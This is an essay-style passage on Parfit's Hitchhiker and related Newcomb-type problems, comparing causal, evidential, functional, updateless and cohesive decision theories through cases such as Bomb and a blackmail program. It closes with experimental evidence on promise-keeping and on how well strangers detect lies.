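Even if the argument from precommitment fails, that wouldn't show that followers of the two theories can blame the hitchhiker's death on the lack of a contract. Meacham states the idea behind this defense as the Binding Principle. On this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The principle would help EDT more than CDT. It excuses both theories when the driver reads the hitchhiker's face, but only EDT when he relies on an unread childhood report, because a follower of CDT would then do badly even if she could bind herself.

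Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it with an old defense of CDT in a problem where a man must choose between two cities. Death has predicted his choice and is waiting for him in the city he will choose. Under CDT, any sign that the man will go to one city is a reason for him to go to the other, so he can't settle on either. The defense is that he would have no trouble if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham replies that the coin changes the problem, because it raises the man's chance of living from almost zero to 50%. In the same way, a contract changes the hitchhiker's situation, and a hitchhiker without one still dies.

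Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid it. His example is cohesive decision theory, which ranks whole strategies using an agent's initial beliefs and requires her to follow the best one. In effect, she should do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. She needs no willpower, foresight or earlier plan, so the theory could require even the hitchhiker who was unconscious to pay. Meacham says that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results of its own, and that standard decision theory might still be the best overall. He insists only that cases like Satan's Apple count against the standard theory.

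This seems right. The unbound hitchhiker would have survived if she had had a contract or if she had followed a different theory, so we can't blame her death on the missing contract alone. But Meacham's criticism also assumes that her death is a counterintuitive result of the theory, and a defender of the relevance claim denies this. Such a defender never needed the Binding Principle, because she thinks that the advice in the desert and the advice in the city are both correct, and that some people are in situations where correct advice can't save them.

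Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to another view, that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind herself. He attributes it to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they deny that lacking this ability is a deficiency in rationality. If this view is right, an ideally rational follower of CDT survives with the ordinary driver, and the followers who die are not ideally rational. This would partly defend CDT against the failure claim, but it would also make most of us less than fully rational for a reason that has little to do with how we choose.

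### Deciding only once

Wolfgang Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes since 1976, came to think that CDT can recommend taking one box even without any precommitment device. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that the usual representation of Newcomb's problem leaves out the agent's decision. The decision is a state of mind that may exist long before the act. If it influences the predictor, it is a common cause of the prediction and the act. In that case, deciding to take one box causes that box to be full, so CDT recommends deciding this way.

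Spohn does not think every correlation should guide our choices. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, you may as well smoke. But suppose the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Then you should not even have the desire, and if you are rational, you won't smoke.

Spohn admits that his account of Newcomb's problem has a weak point, because people usually hear about the boxes only when they are standing in front of them. He suggests that they may have been committed to taking one box all along and discover this by thinking about it. Similarly, he says, you probably believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever asking yourself the question. The comparison doesn't seem close enough, since it is stranger to have an unnoticed commitment to lose money in a situation you have never heard of. Schwarz takes Spohn to be proposing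 that we bind ourselves in advance to take one box, and answers with Newcomb's Revenge, where people who have done so are worse off.

The hitchhiker's case avoids Spohn's weak point, because the driver asks her in the desert whether she will pay. If she decides then, her decision shows in her face and also causes her to pay later. She makes no second decision at the cash machine, just as you make none when you go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to decide again later has not really decided yet. His account combines elements of sophisticated and resolute choice, because people can sometimes leave decisions until later and sometimes settle a whole course of action in advance. He doesn't claim to know the general rule for when to do which, and thinks nobody does.

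This is an attractive description of how an honest person pays a debt. But a follower of CDT who knows she will be free to keep her money needs some way to stop herself from reopening the question. Spohn's diagrams show what happens if she has one, but not how to get it. His account also suits the toxin puzzle better than Parfit's Hitchhiker. He allows that people can sincerely decide something and later change their minds, like a woman who firmly intends to marry a man and two weeks later firmly intends not to. A decision like hers would be enough to earn the money for intending to drink the toxin, but not to get a lift from a driver who predicts what the hitchhiker will do.

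## What must a theory accept in order to recommend paying?

An unbound hitchhiker who follows FDT or Meacham's cohesive decision theory would get out of the desert, while one who follows EDT or CDT would not. This doesn't show that either of the first two theories is correct, since a theory can be right about one case and badly wrong about others. But the claim that EDT and CDT fail here becomes much stronger if some theory can recommend paying without recommending anything worse than refusal. To judge what such a theory must accept, we first need to know which part of EDT and CDT makes the hitchhiker refuse.

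### Where the refusal comes from

Suppose the hitchhiker faints after talking to the driver and wakes up blindfolded, unable to tell whether she is in the city or still in the desert. She can use a phone to authorize a payment of 1,000 dollars, which will go through only if she is in the city. The driver has already predicted, with 99% accuracy, whether she will authorize it.

EDT recommends authorizing the payment. If she authorizes it, there is a 99% chance that she is in the city, so her expected utility is −10,990. If she doesn't, it is −990,000. These are the same figures we found for the two policies in the desert. So a follower of EDT refuses at the cash machine only because she conditions on having arrived.

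CDT recommends refusing even with the blindfold on. Let $r$ be the probability that the driver has rescued her. Nothing she does now can change $r$, so authorizing the payment costs her an expected $1{,}000r$ and gains her nothing. CDT recommends paying only if she is choosing a policy that takes effect before the driver reads her, because only then can her choice cause the rescue.

A theory that recommends paying at the cash machine therefore has to depart from CDT in two ways. It has to give weight to the outcome in which she dies in the desert, even though she knows it didn't happen, and treat the driver's decision as varying with her choice. EDT does the second but not the first.

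### Can it hurt to know where you are?

A follower of EDT who is still in the desert should want the blindfold, because if the driver knows she will be wearing it when she decides, it helps her as much as a binding contract would. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming. They say it is a commonplace in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. The reasoning is that she can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. Yet a follower of EDT would pay not to see whether Newcomb's second box is full. A follower of FDT wouldn't, because she takes one box whether or not she can see inside.

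But the economic principle assumes that nobody else reacts to what you know. If an insurer turns away everyone who has taken a certain genetic test, an accurate test can harm a perfectly rational person. The hitchhiker likewise suffers because the driver foresees what she will do once she knows where she is, and reacts to it. A defender of EDT can say that this restates the old complaint about bad outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this, as they do with the argument from precommitment.

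### Three theories that recommend paying

FDT makes both of the departures from CDT at once. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as follows:

$$\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

$P$ stands for the agent's probabilities, $G$ for a graph of what depends on what, $x$ for her observations and $V$ for the utility of the outcome. The expression with underlined letters names the output of her decision procedure given those inputs. The formula selects the act $a$ with the highest expected $V$ when we set that output to $a$. CDT instead sets the physical act and conditions on $x$. In FDT, $x$ only determines which output to set.

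At the cash machine, $x$ is the observation that she is in the city. The calculation goes like this:

1. Set the output for $x$ to "pay". The driver's judgment depends on this output, so he rescues her with probability 0.99, and her expected utility is −10,990.
2. Set the output for $x$ to "refuse". He now rescues her with probability 0.01, and her expected utility is −990,000.
3. The first number is higher, so she pays.

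She knows she is in the city, but she doesn't use this fact to rule out the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the driver and her procedure "subjunctive dependence". They compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but it would be odd to imagine one working properly and showing something else.

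The calculation assumes that the driver's judgment is linked to the hitchhiker's decision procedure in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing the graph, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that many predictors don't run anything like your decision procedure. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor has noticed only your nationality. FDT would then seem to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. A driver who reads the hitchhiker's face may be responding to her procedure, because her expression depends on what she has concluded she will do. But if another driver goes by her accent and is right just as often, FDT seems to recommend paying the first driver and cheating the second. Demski suggested that FDT's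 defenders could accept this kind of result, but MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its motivation.

Updateless decision theory makes updateless evaluation a general rule, with policies that cover every situation the agent might face. In his replies to MacAskill, Demski compares this to a single-player game drawn as a tree of possible moves. Game theorists usually require a plan to be best from every point the player might reach, but an updateless theory requires only that it be best from the start. MacAskill objected that this would have you order the avocado sandwich you once expected to prefer, even after tasting both avocado and hummus and liking hummus better. Demski replied that "order whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than always ordering avocado, even from the earlier point of view. So an updateless agent does use what she learns. Her choices differ from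 an updating agent's only when what she would do in one situation affects how things go for her in another, as with the driver.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which also ranks whole strategies, gives the same advice about the driver without mentioning decision procedures or their outputs. A person may or may not follow a given strategy, so it isn't strange to suppose that she follows a different one. As with the updateless theory, we still have to say what varies with the strategy. If we count only what the strategy causes, a report written about the hitchhiker when she was a child may not count. If we also count what the strategy is evidence for, the report matters as much as her face does.

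Ranking policies in advance also has an advantage in a case where following EDT looks like a plain mistake. A homeowner hears a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay him 1,000 dollars when she gets the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of EDT who gets the letter will pay, because paying shows that she has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether she has them. If one house in five has termites, a policy of paying costs 200,800 dollars on average, compared with 200,000 for a policy of refusing. An updateless agent refuses to pay, as do followers of CDT and FDT.

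### The thousand dollars in plain sight

Theories that recommend paying have implications in other cases that are harder to accept. The mildest of these cases is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the million before she chooses. It has the same structure as the hitchhiker's choice, so these theories will normally recommend leaving the 1,000 dollars behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the case with FDT's formula. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if she found the second one empty. If her procedure's output on seeing a full box is to take only that box, her expected utility is

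$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000q = 990{,}000 + 10q$$

If the output is to take both, it is

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000q = 10{,}010 + 990q$$

The prediction depends only on what she does on seeing a full box, so she loses nothing by taking both when the second is empty. This makes $q$ equal to 1, and the totals are 990,010 and 11,000. The difference is 979,010, which is also what being a payer is worth to the hitchhiker.

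But the agent can see the million while she does this sum. She will get it whatever she decides, so she gains nothing by leaving the thousand. In Schwarz's version, the predictor simply predicts whether she will take one box. Schwarz takes FDT to recommend leaving the thousand even if she can see that the other box is empty, which would leave her with nothing.

Someone happy to pay the driver may not mind any of this much. The sums are small, and it is hard to say why a thousand dollars should matter more in one case than the other.

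### The blackmailer at the door

The sums are larger in a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

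EDT and CDT recommend paying, because 1,000 dollars is less than 1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing, because a victim who refuses would probably never have received the threat. If $e$ is the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, then refusers lose $1{,}000{,}000e$ on average. Payers always get the threat and lose 1,000. Refusing is the better policy when $e$ is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, for instance, refusers lose an average of 900 dollars. At 0.11% they lose 1,100, and FDT recommends paying. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip.)

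When the error rate is 0.09%, the policy of refusing saves 100 dollars on average. But a refuser who does get the letter loses 1,000,000 dollars when she could have lost 1,000. Gauthier tried to find a principle on which we should keep promises but not carry out threats that have failed. FDT doesn't make this distinction, because it selects outputs only by how much utility they lead to.

Schwarz makes the case starker by lowering the demand to one dollar. The victim knows she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks that of course she should pay. FDT implies that people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but he asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

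Schwarz's example requires an even better predictor than it seems to. If ruin costs 1,000,000 dollars and the demand is for one dollar, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. So FDT would recommend paying any human blackmailer. Its defenders can say that our intuitions come from a world in which nobody predicts that well. But this doesn't make refusing look any more sensible in the case Schwarz describes.

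### Bomb

MacAskill goes further with a case he calls Bomb. You have to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs 100 dollars. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note telling you that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behavior again.

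EDT and CDT recommend taking Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your procedure's output were Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, so there would be no bomb and you would save 100 dollars.

The policy of taking Left can look good in advance. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars ($10^{12}$). With a policy of taking Left, you meet a bomb with probability $10^{-24}$, so your expected loss is a trillionth of a dollar. A policy of taking Right costs 100 dollars. Taking Left would still be the better policy if burning to death were ten trillion times as bad as we supposed. But once you can see the bomb, taking Left means burning to death to save 100 dollars.

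We can compare this with the earlier cases by asking what each policy gains in advance and what it costs on the spot:

| Act | Cost on the spot | Gain from the policy in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the driver | 1,000 | 979,010 |
| Leaving the thousand when you see the million | 1,000 | 979,010 |
| Refusing the blackmailer, who errs 0.09% of the time | 999,000 | 100 |
| Taking Left in Bomb | About a trillion | Just under 100 |

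MacAskill uses Bomb to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain which situation you are in and what each option will bring you, you should choose the option with the highest utility. He says we can't dismiss the principle on the grounds that nobody is ever completely certain of anything, because we could state a similar one for people who are nearly certain.

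The hitchhiker at the cash machine is in this position, so any theory that recommends paying must violate Guaranteed Payoffs. This is the only drawback that all such theories have to accept.

How serious it is to reject the principle that we should choose the option we know to be best depends on why the principle appeals to us. It may appeal because following it is a good policy in nearly every situation where we know all the payoffs, since nobody has predicted our choice and made our circumstances depend on the prediction. The hitchhiker's case is one of the few where following it is a bad policy, so someone who feels sure that she should pay can reasonably treat the case as a counterexample. But if she relies on that intuition, she can hardly dismiss other people's intuition that they shouldn't choose a box they know contains a bomb.

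### Can we pay the driver and avoid the bomb?

Ideally, a theory would accept the losses in the first two rows of the table and reject the others. It could do this by accepting a loss on the spot only when the policy's gain, judged in advance, is greater than the act's loss, judged when the time comes. An agent who followed this rule would pay the driver, leave the thousand behind, pay the blackmailer and take Right.

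An updateless theorist will object that this rule counts the loss twice. The figures in the last column already include it, weighted by its probability. The rule also won't satisfy MacAskill, because paying the driver violates Guaranteed Payoffs too. And it can still recommend gruesome acts. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, describes a predictor who simulates you while everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. He wakes you if he predicts that you will painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, and otherwise leaves you asleep. He is right 99.9% of the time, and waking is very good for you. The policy of cutting off your leg therefore raises your chance of ever waking from 0.1% to 99.9%. If waking is worth much more to you than a leg, the compromise rule implies that you should cut off your leg, even though by then it can't affect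 whether you were woken.

This example resembles the hitchhiker's case more closely than Bomb does. The predictor's service is worth far more than his fee, and people who won't pay it lose nearly everything. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep her leg has to find some other difference between the two cases. The fees differ in size, but paying 1,000 dollars and getting nothing in return is also a loss. Perhaps many of us would pay the driver partly because we can't quite stop thinking of the money as a debt.

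Demski defends the recommendation to take Left in Bomb. He argues that MacAskill describes the problem from the standpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb, but that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that generate the problem. Nearly everyone whose policy is to take Left saves 100 dollars. Objecting because of the one case in a trillion trillion is like calling a bet irrational because you lost it, even though the odds were extremely good.

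But the comparison with gambling is imperfect, because a gambler can't take back his stake after the dice have landed, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right. If gamblers could withdraw their stakes on seeing that they had lost, they would be foolish not to. Demski could answer that no casino would offer good odds to people who do this, just as the driver offers no lifts to people who won't pay. That is true, and it is a good reason to want to be someone who doesn't withdraw. The two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason not to withdraw once the dice have landed.

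A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left, she will take Left. If you then see a bomb, the predictor has made her one mistake, and her prediction didn't depend on what you do when you see a bomb. An updateless theory therefore recommends Right, and the problem disappears. But if the simulation also sees a bomb, you might be the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and that if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. The commenter thinks that updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because it evaluates whole histories of the world and can't give special weight to the person who is choosing. Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would have wanted to bind herself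 to Left before opening her eyes, and the first agreed but pointed out that she hadn't done so.

### Whose probabilities?

To judge policies by earlier beliefs, we need to know which earlier beliefs to use. In Bomb, the case description gives the predictor's error rate. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, it seems natural to use what the hitchhiker believed in the desert after hearing the driver's offer. But if the driver had studied her through binoculars or relied on the childhood report, we would have to use beliefs she held even earlier.

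Even people who would pay the driver can worry about how early the beliefs used to choose a policy should be, because earlier beliefs are often worse. Suppose that as a child the hitchhiker was almost certain that an angel rewards everyone who it foresees will burn their savings at forty, even if they have lost their faith by then. She is now forty and knows that there is no angel. The policy that looked best to her as a child was to burn the money even if she stopped believing in the angel. If she has to follow that policy, she must burn her savings despite what she now knows.

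One obvious remedy is to start instead from the beliefs that a sensible person would have had without certain pieces of evidence. But then we have to say which pieces. She should forget that she has reached the city, and remember that the driver is accurate and that there are no angels. We could easily choose whatever list gives the answers we already want. Perhaps nobody has ever held the resulting beliefs, and it is unclear why someone who now knows better should act on them.

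Followers of EDT and CDT don't have this problem, since they use everything they know. They still need prior probabilities, but bad priors usually do less damage as evidence comes in. In an updateless theory, a possibility can keep its full initial influence even after the agent has ruled it out.

### Supposing the impossible

FDT also has a drawback. If it recommends paying, then "pay" is the output of a mathematical function for a certain input. To evaluate refusing, someone who follows FDT has to suppose that the function gives a different output for that input, which is impossible. This is much like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

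Schwarz raises three worries about this supposition. First, mathematicians who suppose something impossible in a proof by contradiction accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Second, someone who makes the supposition while remaining certain of basic arithmetic has incoherent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Third, the supposition concerns what FDT recommends to anybody who faces the problem, not just one event at one time, and it isn't clear what we may hold fixed about its recommendations in other problems.

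He shows how far the supposition reaches with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have been born. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he leads a much worse life than a follower of CDT would.

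Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good account of impossible suppositions. They think the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. This comparison helps a hitchhiker who is still working out what FDT recommends, but it helps less if she already knows.

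Schwarz wonders why updateless and cohesive theories need the impossible supposition. The hitchhiker could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses to pay, which is possible. Because these theories compare policies, they can use such suppositions when the driver simply responds to what kind of person she is. So a theory can recommend paying an ordinary driver without impossible suppositions, although it must still reject Guaranteed Payoffs.

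A LessWrong post of August 2025 argued that critiques of FDT often come from confusion about problems like Newcomb's. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues instead that FDT gives hardly any advice. Suppose that a predictor runs a program that resembles your decision procedure but isn't identical to it. If your procedure had a different output, which it couldn't, would the program have a different output too? The essay argues that there is no fact of the matter. It also argues that FDT's defenders can't appeal to the correlation between the outputs, because FDT would then become a version of EDT that ignores observations. It would advise people not to smoke merely because smoking is correlated with a lesion, even when smoking itself is harmless.

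Some readers of the essay replied that CDT is no better off, since nobody has fully explained what it means to intervene on a cause either. Demski had made a similar point in 2019, noting that CDT also takes the structure of a problem as given. The point is fair, but everyone agrees about the causes at the cash machine. They don't agree about whether the prediction of a driver who judges her by her accent depends on her decision procedure, and under FDT that determines whether she should pay him.

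## How often do real people face a choice like the hitchhiker's?

No real driver can predict what strangers will do with 99% accuracy from their faces or accents, and few real travelers care only about survival and money. If EDT and CDT lead to disaster only for people who are nothing like us, the failure claim loses much of its practical interest. The relevance claim may lose some of its point too, since "which act is best now?" could be a good question for ordinary people, provided that the best act is usually to pay.

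### What the story leaves out

Someone who cheated a driver in real life would often lose by it. He might tell other people, refuse to help her again or take her to court. She might feel guilty, or mind that he was worse off. The story excludes all of this, and putting any of it back can make paying the best act at the cash machine:

| What we restore | Paying is the best act if ... |
|---|---|
| Reputation | the chance that others hear of it, times what this would cost her, is more than 1,000 dollars |
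| Repeated dealings | the chance that she will need this driver to save her life again is more than one in 1,000 |
| Law | the chance of a judgment against her, times its cost, is more than 1,000 dollars |
| Guilt | she would give more than 1,000 dollars to avoid feeling it |
| Concern for the driver | she cares more about his having the money than about having it herself |

The figure for repeated dealings assumes that the driver will rescue the hitchhiker next time if she has paid and leave her to die if she has cheated him. EDT and CDT give the same answer in every row, because refusing to pay would both cause the loss, which matters to CDT, and be evidence that the loss will follow, which matters to EDT. A hitchhiker with any of these reasons to pay can ignore what happened in the desert and consider only what will happen next.

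Concern for the driver has to be surprisingly strong. Schwarz shows how concern for others can help in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Whatever her clone does, a selfish Twinky does better by confessing. But if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she should stay silent, because her silence reduces their total sentence from ten years to two if the clone stays silent, and the total is ten either way if the clone confesses.

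The same amount of concern would leave the hitchhiker indifferent about paying, because paying only moves 1,000 dollars from one person to another, whereas Twinky's silence can save eight years of prison. The hitchhiker has a reason to pay only if she thinks the driver needs the money more than she does, cares about him more than about herself, or wants to repay him in particular.

### Does this answer the objection?

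Schwarz proposes building an agent who follows CDT and cares about others. He also applies this idea to blackmail. If a victim has enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT recommends that he refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Similarly, a strong desire to keep her word would save the hitchhiker without a new decision theory.

She would then no longer be the selfish hitchhiker of the story, so Schwarz's proposal doesn't get the original hitchhiker rescued. A defender of FDT can object that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to people whatever they want. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct.

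Even people who care about keeping promises can face the hitchhiker's problem if the price is high enough. Suppose that guilt and a bad reputation together would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $5,000. She will pay a driver who asks for $1,000. If he asks for $20,000, she won't pay once she is in the city. He can foresee this, so he may leave her to die, although she would gladly have paid $20,000 to live. How often real people face such a problem therefore depends on how much they care about keeping their word and how well others can foresee whether they will.

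### Do people keep promises that they could safely break?

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a game once, for money, with an anonymous partner. Player A could stay out, which gave both players 5 dollars, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die, which gave A 12 dollars unless it came up one. Since A could get nothing even if B rolled, A could never be sure that B had cheated.

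When the players could not communicate, 44% of B players chose to roll, but 67% did when B could first send A a written message. Many of the messages contained promises. In this treatment and a similar one where staying out paid each player 7 dollars, 79% of B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt. On their theory, B feels guilty in proportion to how far she thinks she is letting A down. Let $\tau$ be how likely she thinks A thought it that she would roll, and let $\gamma$ be her sensitivity to guilt. A expected about $10\tau$ dollars, so cheating costs B $10\gamma\tau$ in guilt and saves her 4 dollars. She should roll if

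$$10\gamma\tau > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma\tau > 0.4$$

The rescued hitchhiker would save 1,000 dollars by not paying but feel guilt of $1{,}000\gamma\tau$, so she should pay only if $\gamma\tau > 1$. If the driver trusted her as much as A trusted B, she needs to be two and a half times as sensitive to guilt as B, because A gains more than twice what B gives up. The experiment may therefore overstate how many selfish-looking strangers would pay the driver, although it leaves out gratitude for a rescue.

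Another difference is that B had to choose before learning whether A had trusted her, like the blindfolded hitchhiker in the last section. Even a selfish B who followed EDT might have had some reason to roll if she took her own choice as evidence of whether A had trusted her.

People might also keep a promise because they made it, and not because of what others expect. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg 2008) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In each round, 192 students in Jena, Germany, chatted in pairs by computer, and most promised to roll if chosen to decide. The computer then chose one person in each pair to decide, with B's payoffs in euros, and gave half of these people a new partner. Those who were switched could read what someone else had promised their new partner, who didn't know about the switch and so still expected the promise to be kept.

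Of the people who had made a promise to their partner, 73% rolled. When promisers had a new partner who had received the promise from someone else, only 54% rolled, even though they thought both kinds of partner expected about the same from them. So keeping their own word seems to have mattered to them, apart from any disappointment they would cause.

The other player in Vanberg's game had no choice to make, so nobody rewarded the deciders for being trustworthy. The deciders had already learned their role, just as the hitchhiker has already learned that she is in the city. Some of them may have thought like followers of FDT, and taken their partners' choices to depend on the same reasoning as their own. But Schwarz's explanation is simpler: people want to keep their promises. Worries about being watched don't seem to explain promise-keeping either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*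 describes a double-blind repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, with results statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

Still, a sizeable minority of people in experiments broke promises to strangers for small sums. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 21% of those who made promises broke them to gain 4 dollars, as did 27% of the people in Vanberg's experiment who made promises and kept the same partners.

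### How well can strangers read each other?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest average in any group was 73%.

If the driver is right 54% of the time, a hitchhiker who would pay expects 0.54 × (−1,000) + 0.46 × (−1,000,000) = −460,540. A hitchhiker who would refuse expects 0.54 × (−1,000,000) = −540,000. The payer still does better by 79,460, but this advantage is less than a tenth of what it was with the original driver.

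This calculation assumes that he judges truths and lies equally well. In fact, people lean towards belief, and Bond and DePaulo found that they correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. They also found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed, as a dying hitchhiker certainly does. The last row of the table supposes that this makes the driver ten percentage points more suspicious of everyone:

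| Driver | Payer expects | Refuser expects | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 54% of truths and 54% of lies | −460,540 | −540,000 | 79,460 |
| Right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies | −390,610 | −470,000 | 79,390 |
| Right about 51% of truths and 57% of lies | −490,510 | −570,000 | 79,490 |

The advantage hardly changes, because honesty raises the chance of rescue by eight percentage points in each case. The result depends on the assumption that the hitchhiker's life is worth a thousand times the fee. At 54% accuracy, being a payer is the better policy only if the ride is worth more than 6.75 times the fee. If the hitchhiker would only miss a flight worth 5,000 dollars to her, a payer would expect to lose 2,840 dollars and a refuser 2,700 dollars.

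The 2011 article *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* thus has a point, at least about ordinary stakes, when it calls the 54% rate "hardly impressive". Bond and DePaulo, by contrast, describe people's ability to detect lies as "nontrivial".

The calculation also assumes that the driver lets his impression decide, and a sensible driver might not. In studies where half the statements were lies, 54% of the statements people accepted were true, as were 44% of those they rejected. If half of all hitchhikers would pay, a driver this accurate can expect about 541 dollars from one he believes and about 442 from one he doesn't. If he cares only about money, his impression should affect his decision only when the trip costs between 442 and 541 dollars. If it costs less, he should take everyone, and if it costs more, he should take nobody, so in either case the hitchhiker gains nothing by being honest.

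These studies may underestimate how well a real driver could judge the hitchhiker, since the typical statement lasted 52 seconds and he could talk to her for longer. They also measure whether people can spot a lie, but the driver needs to predict what she will do. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested something closer to that in 1993. In their experiment, 99 people talked in groups of three strangers for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma for a few dollars. Each player predicted whether the other two would cooperate, and the predictions were better than chance.

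*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) repeated the experiment three times with some changes. Players beat chance in the second and third studies but not in the first. In a combined analysis of these and three earlier studies, including the original, the odds that players predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for people who cooperated as for people who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If players were equally good at recognizing both kinds of people, this would be an accuracy of just under 60%. The results varied a lot between studies, and some players may have cooperated because they suspected they would meet again on campus.

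People do worse when they don't know what to look for. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) reports an experiment in which 105 students chatted for ten minutes before being told about the game. Their predictions of who would defect were no better than chance. The driver has an easier task, because he can ask the hitchhiker whether she will pay and watch her answer. But the result counts against the idea that everyone we meet can see our character.

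### Emotions as commitments

Frank has an explanation for why people might be readable. In the model that Manson and colleagues attribute to him and the economist Jack Hirshleifer, emotions such as sympathy and gratitude lead people to be generous even when they don't benefit from it. These emotions also produce expressions that are hard to fake, so generous people can recognize each other and work together. A grateful hitchhiker would then have something like a binding contract without having to foresee the need for one.

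The difficulty is explaining why cheats haven't learned to look grateful. Manson and colleagues point out that a mutation allowing cheats to produce the right expressions with little effort would spread. They think an arms race between deceivers and skeptical observers could instead leave us with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* attributes to Frank the view that evolution will favor closer scrutiny where cheats do more damage, and adds that it may also favor manipulation where cheats have more to gain. The hitchhiker could save her life by fooling the driver, who risks only the cost of a trip.

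The evidence for reliable expressions is mixed. Manson and colleagues looked at four gestures that an earlier study had linked to selfish play, such as crossing one's arms and touching one's face, and found that they predicted nothing. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, describes later work by Bond and DePaulo in which people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not. A hitchhiker who is lying but looks honest may therefore do better than one who is honest but doesn't look it.

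### How common are such problems?

Soares claimed in a 2014 essay that problems like Newcomb's are everywhere, and the reader who argued with Schwarz about vengeful demons was citing that essay. But Soares and Schwarz disagree less than that exchange suggests. Schwarz had already granted that cases with the structure of blackmail or Twinky's dilemma "arguably come up a lot", and did throughout our evolution. He said that Newcomb's problem itself practically never arises. So they can agree that we constantly treat people according to how we expect them to act, and still disagree about how often CDT gives bad results once we count everything that people want.

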